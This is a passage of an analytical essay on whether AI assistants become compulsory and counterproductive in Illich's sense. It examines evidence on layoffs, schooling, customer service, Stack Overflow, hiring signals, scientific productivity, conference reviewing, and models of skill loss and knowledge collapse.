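The most direct evidence of a penalty for doing without AI comes from a Gallup survey of more than 23,000 Americans in February 2026. James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that 62 per cent of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50 per cent of people who still had jobs. These figures imply that people who rarely or never used AI were about 1.6 times as likely as more frequent users to be among the laid-off. A gap remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff.

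The gap in layoff risk was widest in technology. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) put the predicted probability of a layoff at about 6 per cent for tech workers who used AI at least monthly and 18 per cent for those who used it less. Tech workers also use AI most often, so the result is consistent with the penalty for not using AI growing as others adopt it. But the data compare industries at one time, and a proper test would follow the same occupation as adoption rose.

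The tech result also comes from a small sample. The survey included 660 laid-off workers, 13 per cent of them from technology, which suggests about 85 people. Employers may have cut jobs where AI was of little use, or kept the more enthusiastic employees, who also tended to try new tools. NDTV reports that Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, called AI's role in job cuts an open question.

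Only 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their job, though James and Pendell point out that some may not have known why. Even a higher figure would not have shown that workers are penalised for refusing AI, because a company that replaces its whole translation department with software also lays off the translators who used AI every day.

Most people's jobs don't yet require AI. In August 2026, 16 per cent of American employees used it daily and 32 per cent at least a few times a week, while 47 per cent used it less than a few times a year or never. Daily use was 44 per cent in technology, 29 per cent in finance and 24 per cent in professional services, but between 8 and 17 per cent in the other industries Gallup tracks. The surveys count more than general assistants as AI, so these figures probably overstate how many people use one at work.

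Many workers also stop using AI. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026 to compare the same people's answers from one survey to the next. "Frequent" use means at least a few times a week, and "never" includes people who used AI once a year or less.

| Use at one survey | Never at the next (%) | Occasional at the next (%) | Frequent at the next (%) |
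|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.4 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| Occasional | 17.5 | 54.6 | 27.9 |
| Frequent | 7.1 | 15.5 | 77.3 |

About one in fourteen frequent users had stopped or almost stopped using AI by the next survey, which would be surprising if stopping usually got people sacked. But Makridis included only people with jobs. Someone who stopped using AI, lost her job and was still looking for another would have dropped out of the comparison, so the comparison can't establish that stopping does no harm.

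The same problem affects the reasons non-users give. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that in organisations that provide AI tools, 46 per cent of non-users said they preferred to keep working as they did, and 43 per cent said they were ethically opposed to using AI. A lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2026) had tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up. These people had refused to use AI and kept their jobs, at least so far.

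Senior managers' own use is shallow too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Most of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If that is right, few employees can have fallen far behind simply because colleagues with AI were producing more. Employers who punished people for not using AI during those years were probably acting on what they expected it to do. The executives did expect larger effects over the next three years, and the agents available in late 2026 can do much more than the tools they were describing.

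At some technology and consulting firms, refusing to use AI is now risky. Programmers may also use it because they like it, and some were unwilling to work without it in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Most American employees still seem able to work without an assistant, and there is little evidence that this has become harder than it was before assistants existed.

### Schools that require AI and schools that forbid it

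Some universities now expect every student to learn to use AI. Ohio State University announced in 2025 that all its students would become fluent in AI, starting with the class of 2029. Purdue University made "AI working competency" a graduation requirement for undergraduates starting in or after autumn 2026. A student can meet such a requirement and then stop using assistants, but it is harder on a student who objects to AI on principle, unless her lecturer lets her show the same knowledge another way.

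Some schools forbid AI. British exam boards treat it as malpractice when students submit AI-generated coursework as their own, and some American universities have gone back to handwritten exams. In an exam hall, a student who avoids assistants is at no disadvantage, and she may do better than classmates who have been copying answers all year.

The pressure is greater when homework counts towards the grade and teachers can't tell who had help. The Turkish trial gives a rough idea of how much the marking scheme matters. Students with the open chatbot scored 13.7 marks more in practice than students with only books and notes, but 5.4 marks less in the exam. If h is the share of the grade that comes from practice, the student without the chatbot ends up behind when

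13.7h > 5.4(1 − h)

which is true once h is above about 28 per cent. A school that gave homework 40 per cent of the grade would reward the students who had learned less. This assumes that students would use the chatbot at home as they did in class, and they might well copy more with nobody watching.

Students who compete for places then have a reason to use an assistant even if they know it will harm their learning. If teachers also make homework harder because everyone's answers have improved, N falls and the pressure grows as more students use assistants. This pressure is easier to undo than dependence on cars, because a school can put more weight on supervised exams next term, while a city needs longer to move its shops back within walking distance. So parts of education do compel students to use AI, but this depends more on how schools award marks than on how many students use it.

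### Getting through to a person

In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. The next year its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered service quality, and that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 after it introduced an AI voice system, then reversed the decision within weeks.

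Customers of both companies could leave, but people who depend on a public office usually have no alternative. Suppose a benefits office closes its counter and answers the phone with an assistant. A claimant whose payments have stopped by mistake may know what went wrong and be able to explain it clearly, but she can't reach a person. She hasn't lost any skill, but she can't avoid the assistant, whatever her views on AI.

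This differs from pressure to use ChatGPT or Gemini, because the office chooses the assistant and the claimant may use it only once a year. It still fits Illich's definition if the office removes every other way of meeting the need. A service should therefore be judged by whether callers can still reach a person, how long they wait, and whether that person has the authority to fix mistakes. A phone line with a two-hour queue formally offers human help but isn't a practical alternative. Klarna and the Australian bank show that companies sometimes restore human help, but two cases are too few to estimate how often others withdraw it.

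### Where programmers ask questions and readers click

An alternative can decay even if nobody decides to close it. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers post questions and volunteers answer them publicly so others with the same problem can find the answers later. In 2024 del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to those sites.

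The researchers found no significant change in how users voted on the remaining posts, and activity fell among experienced users as well as new ones, so the site seems to have lost more than easy or badly written questions. The decline continued, from roughly 100,000 questions a month when ChatGPT appeared to fewer than 5,000 in December 2025. The later figures have no comparison group, and the site was already shrinking before ChatGPT, partly because many newcomers found it unfriendly. Still, such a steep fall would be hard to explain without AI assistants.

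The old answers are still online, so a programmer with a ten-year-old problem has lost almost nothing. One who gets stuck on a library released this year has far fewer volunteers to ask, though she can still read the documentation, write to the library's developers or ask a colleague. This is the clearest case so far of N falling as others adopt AI assistants, but it covers only one way of getting help with programming.

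Something similar may be happening to websites that depend on search engines for their readers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to the results page, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits with a summary. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for particular kinds of question, including some that people might have settled without clicking anyway.

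Newer figures show the same pattern. In early 2026 the Reuters Institute published data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google searches had sent about a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Yet in October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). People can therefore search more while making fewer visits to the pages they used to search for.

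A reader who distrusts AI summaries can scroll past them, and the pages underneath are mostly still there. She would lose that alternative only if sites closed or stopped publishing because they had too few visitors. This is plausible for small sites that depend on advertising, but the figures on clicks don't measure how often it happens. Some publishers have also lost readers to social media and video. For now, looking things up without an assistant is less convenient than it was, but still possible.

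### Why a free assistant doesn't restore the choice

Microsoft's managers were to count employees' use of competitors' AI tools as well as Microsoft's own. Competition therefore let an employee choose which assistant to use, but she could not satisfy her manager without using one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would end a commercial monopoly if enough people used them. But Stack Overflow would be no busier if every programmer switched from ChatGPT to an open-weight model, and a student under pressure to use AI for homework would feel the same pressure if the model were free.

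Free assistants could even make it harder to refuse one. When an assistant costs £200 a month, an employer or a school has to allow for people who can't afford it. When it's free, anyone without one just seems stubborn. Cheap access is still worth having, especially for people with nobody else to ask, but it raises p and doesn't stop N from falling.

### Customers who want work made by people

Some customers prefer work that people made without AI, which gives those who refuse assistants a selling point. In a series of experiments, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found that people valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began letting members mark their books as "Human Authored".

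The experiments changed the labels, so they suggest that people care where a picture came from, even when they can't see it in the picture. Without a label they trust, customers can't tell an illustrator who draws everything by hand from a rival who generates a hundred pictures and picks the best, so the illustrator would have to match the rival's price. People also say they value many things they don't pay extra for, and what they say a picture is worth in an experiment is a poor guide to what a publisher will spend on a cover.

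This demand is likely to protect some novelists, portrait painters and musicians, whose customers care who made the work. It protects bookkeepers much less, because few clients would pay more for accounts prepared without AI.

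## Whether gains for individuals cancel out across a whole field

A bookkeeper who gives in and starts using an assistant should at least finish her work faster. But if every bookkeeper does the same, clients may come to expect more reports for the same fee, and somebody has to find the mistakes in them. Counterproductivity would be worse, because a field would achieve less of its purpose as its members used more AI. Employers would hire worse people, for example, or scientists would discover less.

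### How much time an assistant saves one person

Illich counted the hours a driver works to pay for his car as part of the journey, and Héran's formula for effective speed does the same. A similar sum works for an AI assistant, which may cost little money but takes time to instruct and check. Let p be the time a person spends writing the request, c the time she spends checking the result, f the chance that the result is unusable, and r the time she needs to redo the task by hand. Her average time per task is

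T = p + c + fr

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With an assistant, the writer spends 10 minutes on the request, and one result in four is so poor that she has to write the report herself. If checking takes 20 minutes, her average is 10 + 20 + (0.25 × 60) = 45 minutes, so she saves 15 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 65 minutes, and she would have been faster without the assistant. She breaks even at 35 minutes of checking. Even an assistant that never failed would save her only 10 minutes if she still spent 40 minutes checking its work.

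The formula also shows how a loss of skill can look like a benefit. Suppose that after two years with the assistant the writer is out of practice and needs 90 minutes to write a report by hand. With 20 minutes of checking, her average rises from 45 to 52.5 minutes, because redoing the failures takes longer. Yet the assistant now seems to save her 37.5 minutes per report instead of 15. A large gap between working with and without AI can therefore mean either that the assistant is good or that the person has lost skill.

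### Developers who felt faster than they were

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saves experienced programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 built in, and they took 19 per cent longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent.

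The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4 per cent waiting for it. They also knew their projects extremely well, and experts have less to gain from an assistant because they need less time to do the task by hand. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt quicker and would be some benefit in return for the lost time.

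In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new developers. The returning developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (uncertainty range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true time savings were larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at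 once, which made it hard for them to say how long any single task had taken.

One developer said that doing too much without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. This isn't quite Illich's argument. Walkers in Los Angeles struggle because the city has spread out, whereas this developer could still do the same work on the same project by hand. The developer may have lost some skill, or may simply have found a much faster way to work. METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers expecting AI to speed them up more. Developers in the first trial were wrong to expect a speedup, so the refusals are weak evidence of a real gain, although these developers are more likely to be right because their tools are newer.

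### When someone else does the checking

The writer in the example could save far more time by not checking the reports at all. Suppose she sends each one straight to her manager, who spends 40 minutes on it and returns the bad ones for her to redo. Her average time per report falls to 25 minutes, which saves her 35 minutes but adds 40 to her manager's work. A survey of writers would show that the assistant saves a lot of time, even though the firm would spend five minutes more on each report than before.

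Something like this may be happening in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per change had all grown several times faster than their output. This is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the teams were worse off, because the percentages start from different bases. A team that ships 20 per cent more software while its serious failures rise from one a year to two may still be much better off.

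Denmark has better data on ordinary office work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. Workers who had started using chatbots saw no change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who hadn't. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), gives an average time saving of 2.8 per cent, or about an hour in a 37-hour week.

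Eighty-five per cent of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some also had new tasks because of AI. About 35 per cent of these tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure it followed the rules, such as when teachers tried to detect AI-written homework. In that case the gain does cancel out, because when a pupil saves time by using AI, his teacher spends some of her own time working out whether he wrote the essay. But most of the new tasks were of other kinds, such as drafting text or integrating chatbots into office work.

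Productivity can rise even when pay stays flat. Fortune (2025) reports that workers got back only 3 to 7 per cent of their productivity gains as higher pay, so employers or customers may have kept the rest. The study didn't measure how much the workers produced, and its records end before AI agents came into wide use, so it can't show how the tools of 2026 affect an office.

### Cover letters that stopped helping employers choose

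In a competition for a fixed number of jobs, one person's gain is usually another's loss. On Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, the average job in two popular categories attracted about 51 bids in 2023. If each job goes to one bidder, the average bidder has at most a 2 per cent chance of getting it, however good the cover letters are. Better letters can improve the market as a whole only if they help employers pick the right person.

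In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before ChatGPT, employers hiring for programming jobs on the site preferred letters written specifically for the job. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a bidder's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Economists call this kind of letter a signal. Good workers were more willing to make the effort to write one, so employers could learn something about a worker from it even if they didn't care about her prose. Once anyone could produce a tailored letter with AI, the same difference in tailoring was worth only about $15 and no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job.

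Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages would fall by 5 per cent, but the combined benefit to workers and employers would fall by only 1 per cent, because employers would pay less for the weaker workers and nobody would spend time on letters. The harm would fall mainly on good workers, who could no longer show that they were worth a higher price.

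In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened after the site gave some of its workers an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent. Employers instead paid more attention to workers' ratings from earlier jobs. The researchers found no change over the next five months in how many people employers hired, how many jobs workers completed or how much workers earned.

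AI stopped cover letters from serving their purpose, but the market still worked because employers could judge people by their ratings. Firms that recruit from letters and CVs may not have an alternative like this. Ratings also help only people who already have them, so a talented newcomer may find it harder to get a first job.

Even for workers who didn't use the tool, the advantage of a tailored letter fell by 36 per cent, though some of them may have been using ChatGPT instead. A person who writes every letter herself could therefore lose work without writing any worse, much like the programmer who finds fewer volunteers on Stack Overflow.

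### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists don't compete for a fixed number of discoveries, so their individual gains are less likely to cancel out. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as doing experiments.

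A growing backlog sounds like failure, but it can accompany a gain. Let G be the number of hypotheses a laboratory thinks of in a year, V the number it has time to test, and q the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be right. The number of discoveries, D, is

D = q × min(G, V)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 60 hypotheses a year, could test 80, and finds that a fifth of them are right. It makes 12 discoveries. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 300, the laboratory tests 80 and makes 16 discoveries. It now has 220 untested ideas, and its discoveries have risen by only a third although its ideas have increased fivefold. The bottleneck has moved from thinking to testing, but the laboratory is still better off.

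AI would defeat the laboratory's purpose only if D fell below 12. This could happen if the extra ideas were so poor, or so hard to choose between, that fewer than 15 per cent of those tested were right. It could also happen if scientists spent so long sorting ideas that they ran fewer than 60 experiments. The survey can't rule this out, because it didn't measure how good the hypotheses were. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that many of the hypotheses seemed worth considering.

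Checking seems to take up only part of the time that scientists save with AI. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Someone who saved seven hours and spent half of them checking would still have three and a half left. However, these are scientists' own estimates, and METR's first group of developers couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. The survey also recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and most of the researchers who ran it work for Google, which sells AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98 per cent of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all of them had signed up for a ChatGPT research plan.

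A more serious possibility is that AI draws scientists towards the same questions. About half of the people Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it was making research in their field broader and more ambitious. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, found that scientists who used AI had more influence individually while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. A follower of Illich would look for this kind of result, because each scientist gains from something that may harm the field. But a field can cover fewer topics and still learn more about them, and work from 2024 mostly reflects specialised AI models rather than today's assistants. In the formula, safer projects raise q, and the loss would come from each discovery mattering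 less.

### What research has already gained

AI may also raise q by helping scientists choose what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz at Stanford for existing drugs that could treat liver scarring. He picked two drugs and the company's research agent picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs worked and neither of his did. Five drugs are a tiny sample, and a company naturally reports its successes. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) noted that few AI discoveries had yet been confirmed by experiment.

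Mathematics has gained far more. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In theoretical computer science, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain basic calculations must take. An Anthropic model produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

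Mathematicians had wanted many of these answers for decades, so it's hard to argue that AI is reducing what the field exists to provide. The gains were large partly because computers can do much of the checking, which lets V grow along with G. Checking is slower in biology because researchers still have to wait for cells to grow.

### Twice as many papers at one conference

Mathematicians and computer scientists also want to understand the proofs. Thang Luong, who led work on one of Google DeepMind's mathematical agents, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

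The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already struggling with this. It received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings, and its website lists 1,665 for 2027. The selection committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to judge even if every paper needed only one opinion, and each paper needs several.

Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that AI is improving the quality of research as well as its speed, and that papers made almost entirely by AI are increasingly as good as those at major conferences. But the STOC committee, in *Explaining the New Policies*, expects many more mediocre papers and worries about authors who solve an important problem without understanding the solution. Such a paper adds to knowledge, but its author can't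 answer questions about it, which makes for a poor talk.

The committee therefore changed the rules for 2027. Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names and make their papers public. Both authors and reviewers can use AI. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* state that the presenter must be human and visible, and that reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

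The video is an attempt to replace a signal that AI has weakened. Writing a good paper used to show that the authors understood the subject, and now they have to show it by talking. This takes a lot of time. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would run for nearly 700 hours, though reviewers don't have to watch them. The videos may also work for only a few years, since an author could memorize a script that an AI wrote.

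Limits on submissions create a different problem by making it harder for outsiders to get in. ICLR, a major AI conference, has set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, but only one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the area. The field can no longer judge people by their writing, so it is giving more weight to their record, as with the ratings on Freelancer.com.

Nobody can yet tell whether AI has made STOC worse at its job, because the committee won't announce its choices until February 2027 and the meeting is in June. The answer also depends on what people think the job is. The committee lists two purposes, choosing the best papers and giving researchers a place to meet and learn about new work. AI can help a committee check twice as many papers, but people at a meeting still can't listen to twice as many talks. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community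 survey* asks researchers which goals FOCS, another main conference in the field, should keep, including selecting papers, spreading understanding and introducing young researchers.

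## Whether the harm begins at a threshold

STOC limits each author to five submissions. Nobody has shown that the harm starts at the sixth, but the committee had to set the limit somewhere. Illich made a stronger claim with his second watershed, by which he meant a real turning point that doesn't depend on where people set limits. If AI assistants have such a point, people could use them freely as long as they stayed below it.

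### Three shapes the harm could take

Suppose an accountancy firm wants to know how much work a trainee should give to an AI assistant. The harm could be steady, with each extra hour of use saving time and reducing her skill by about as much as the hour before. Some help could make her better at the job and more help make her worse, which is the pattern Illich described. Or her skill could hardly change until her use passes some level, then drop sharply and not recover when she cuts down a little.

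| Shape | As use rises | As use falls again | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trade-off | Ability falls at a constant rate | Ability recovers at a similar rate | Tests at several levels of use |
| Peak | Results improve, then worsen | Results improve, then return to the starting level | Tests at several levels on both sides of the peak |
| Switch | Little change, then a sharp drop | Ability stays low until use is far below the level where it dropped | Repeated tests of the same people as their use rises and falls |

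A trial that compares people with and without an assistant can't distinguish these shapes, because all three can pass through the same two points. Averages can also hide thresholds. If a hundred trainees each lose ability abruptly, but at different levels of use, the firm's average will decline gradually as use rises.

A firm's accounts won't show whether its staff are losing skills. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which models a whole organisation, finds that AI cuts the wage bill whether or not junior staff still get the practice they need. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds that a loss of skill may stay hidden while the work is familiar.

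### An illustration with one translator

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how a threshold could arise. A translator starts with a skill of 1 and produces 1 unit of work a day. Her skill drifts towards the share of her work that she does unaided, so if she did half of it herself, her skill would end up at 0.5. An assistant of quality A is available for a share q of the work, and she hands over that share whenever A is higher than her skill.

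While A is below 1, she does everything herself and nothing changes. Once A passes 1, she hands over the share q, and her skill settles at 1 − q. Her output, Y, becomes

Y = qA + (1 − q)²

The assistant produces the first part. The second part is the share of the work she still does herself, 1 − q, multiplied by her reduced skill, which is also 1 − q. In the long run, output is below its original level of 1 whenever A lies between 1 and 2 − q. If the assistant is available for 80 per cent of the work, that range is 1 to 1.2.

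| Quality of the assistant | Output on the first day | Skill in the long run | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, from the start | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| 0.9, after long use of a better one | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.76 |

With an assistant of quality 1.1, she produces 8 per cent more than before on the first day, but eventually produces 8 per cent less. Her output drops below its original level once her skill has fallen to 0.6. An agency that tried the assistant for a week might see only the gain.

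If the assistant's quality later drops to 0.9, she still hands over the work, because 0.9 is far better than her own 0.2. The loss therefore persists, even though she would never have started using an assistant of that quality. She would take the work back only if the assistant's quality fell below 0.2 or somebody took the assistant away. Her skill would then recover completely, so in this model giving up the assistant easily reverses the loss, while a gradual decline in its quality does not.

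Illich thought that growth beyond the second watershed made things worse. In the model, the harm to output also begins at a threshold, when the assistant becomes slightly better than the translator, but it ends when the assistant becomes much better. Her skill stays at 0.2, which matters if she enjoys translating or may have to work alone one day. But if the purpose is to get documents translated, a good enough assistant isn't counterproductive, and the harm may be a phase that a profession passes through as assistants improve.

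She would avoid the loss if she looked ahead and refused the assistant of quality 1.1, but she may not be the one who decides. *The Capability Transfer* describes Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap", in which AI leaves a worker worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without it. This can happen when whoever decides how much AI she uses, such as a manager who expects to move on in two years, has a shorter horizon than she does, or when the firm ignores what her skill is worth to her. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a more general model in which more assistance always lowers skill in the long run, but productivity falls only where the damage from lost skill outweighs the direct gain from the AI.

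### Why availability matters as much as quality

At a quality of 1.1, the translator's long-run output stays below 1 unless the assistant is available for more than 90 per cent of her work. Moderate use does the most damage in this model, with output falling to its lowest point, about 0.8, when the assistant is available for 45 per cent of her work. She then hands over enough to lose nearly half her skill but still has to do most of the work with her remaining skill.

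This depends on the leftover work needing the same skill. If the assistant did the translating and she spent the rest of her day talking to clients, she could forget her French without producing any less. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a worker still needs a skill that AI has displaced when the AI fails, is given a case outside its domain or is unavailable. Such cases may be rare but important. An assistant that handles 99 per cent of a doctor's cases could raise her average performance while leaving her unable to deal with the one patient it can't help. The formula wouldn't capture this because it gives every task equal weight.

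Outages also give people practice. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated a population in which people hand more work to AI when it is better at the work and when others are doing the same. With an AI of capability 0.9 that never failed, average skill settled at 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill settled at 0.346. They conclude that perfect reliability leaves people most vulnerable in the long run.

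They are right about skill, but the extra skill comes with worse performance. If people handed over everything whenever the AI worked, their average performance would be 0.9 with the reliable AI and about 0.76 with the unreliable one. Unnoticed mistakes are worse than outages, because the translator at least practises when the assistant is down, but when it mistranslates a clause and nobody notices, she gets a bad translation and no practice.

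### Models in which skill tips over

Park and colleagues also report a threshold. In their simulations, skill stays above 0.8 while AI capability is below 0.8, then falls to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.9. By their measure, which compares AI with human experts on four professional tests, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

The evidence for this threshold is weak. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues took one published decline and chose the rate of forgetting that reproduced it, which would work with almost any shape of curve. For satellite navigation, they turned the correlation of −0.68 among Dahmani and Bohbot's 13 returning drivers into a 30 per cent loss of ability, although a correlation doesn't measure the size of a loss. The threshold of 0.85 also depends on random variation in the simulations. In the underlying equations, a population with full skill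 remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold.

They predict that the loss would be almost irreversible, because they assume that people learn in proportion to the skill they already have. This prediction seems too pessimistic for one person, since beginners learn from teachers and books, and people usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. The prediction is more plausible for a society in which everyone who could teach the skill has died.

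Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show that a tipping point can come from the way people decide how much to hand over. If someone always hands over the same share of her work, p, her skill settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ set at 2, handing over 10 per cent of the work leaves a skill of 0.82, and handing over half leaves 0.33. This is a trade-off with no tipping point.

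The switch appears when people hand over more work whenever the AI does better than they do. They end up either with full skill and no use of AI, or with no skill and complete reliance on it, depending on their skill and use of AI at the start. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's, ends up completely reliant if she initially hands over more than a third of her work. If the AI's skill is 0.8, that threshold is a ninth or less.

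In this model, a better AI therefore leads more people to rely on it completely, but it does each of them less harm. Huang and Vishnoi measure poor performance by the square of the distance from a perfect score of 1. People who rely completely on an AI that scores 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while those who rely on one that scores 0.8 have a loss of only 0.04. The model generously assumes that people who never use AI eventually reach a perfect score. Huang and Vishnoi also consider users who learn from the AI's answers. If that learning is as strong as the forgetting, people who rely completely on the AI keep half its level of skill instead of losing all of their own.

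### When shared knowledge suffers

The translator's skill belongs to her, but she also depends on dictionaries and glossaries that other people wrote. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens to shared knowledge of this kind. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. They assume that

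- knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge;
- people who make an effort to understand their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but ignore this benefit because each contribution is tiny;
- AI gives advice on the case and adds nothing to general knowledge;
- general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge and e the effort each person makes. N is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. General knowledge in the next period is

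Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(Xₜ + λNeₜ))

More accurate advice gives people less reason to make an effort, so effort (e) falls, and then X falls too. Knowledge of the case is then worth less, which discourages effort further.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a single positive level, which is lower the more accurate the AI is. Under a technical condition on how much people know about their own case beforehand, welfare has the peak that Illich described, rising with accuracy up to some level, which can be zero accuracy, and then falling towards zero.

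If the elasticity is above 4, a community in the model can lose all its general knowledge. This happens to any community that starts with too little, and to every community once the AI's accuracy passes a critical level. The long-run stock of knowledge can drop abruptly at that level, but welfare on the high-knowledge path starts to decline before accuracy reaches it.

The number 4 comes from the case where very little knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain it shrinks in proportion to X², while the effort people make shrinks in proportion to X raised to half the elasticity. When the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so the effort people make falls faster than the effort needed.

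In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a better assistant makes things worse because the AI never replaces the general knowledge that people stop producing. The translator's output, by contrast, improves with a better assistant, which eventually produces enough to make up for what she no longer does.

The assumption that AI produces no general knowledge is already false in mathematics, where AI proved famous conjectures in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that does produce general knowledge, and find that such knowledge then can't fall to zero. More accurate personal advice still reduces it, while more discovery by AI increases it. They vary these two abilities separately, but a new AI model usually improves at both, so its overall effect could be to raise or lower general knowledge.

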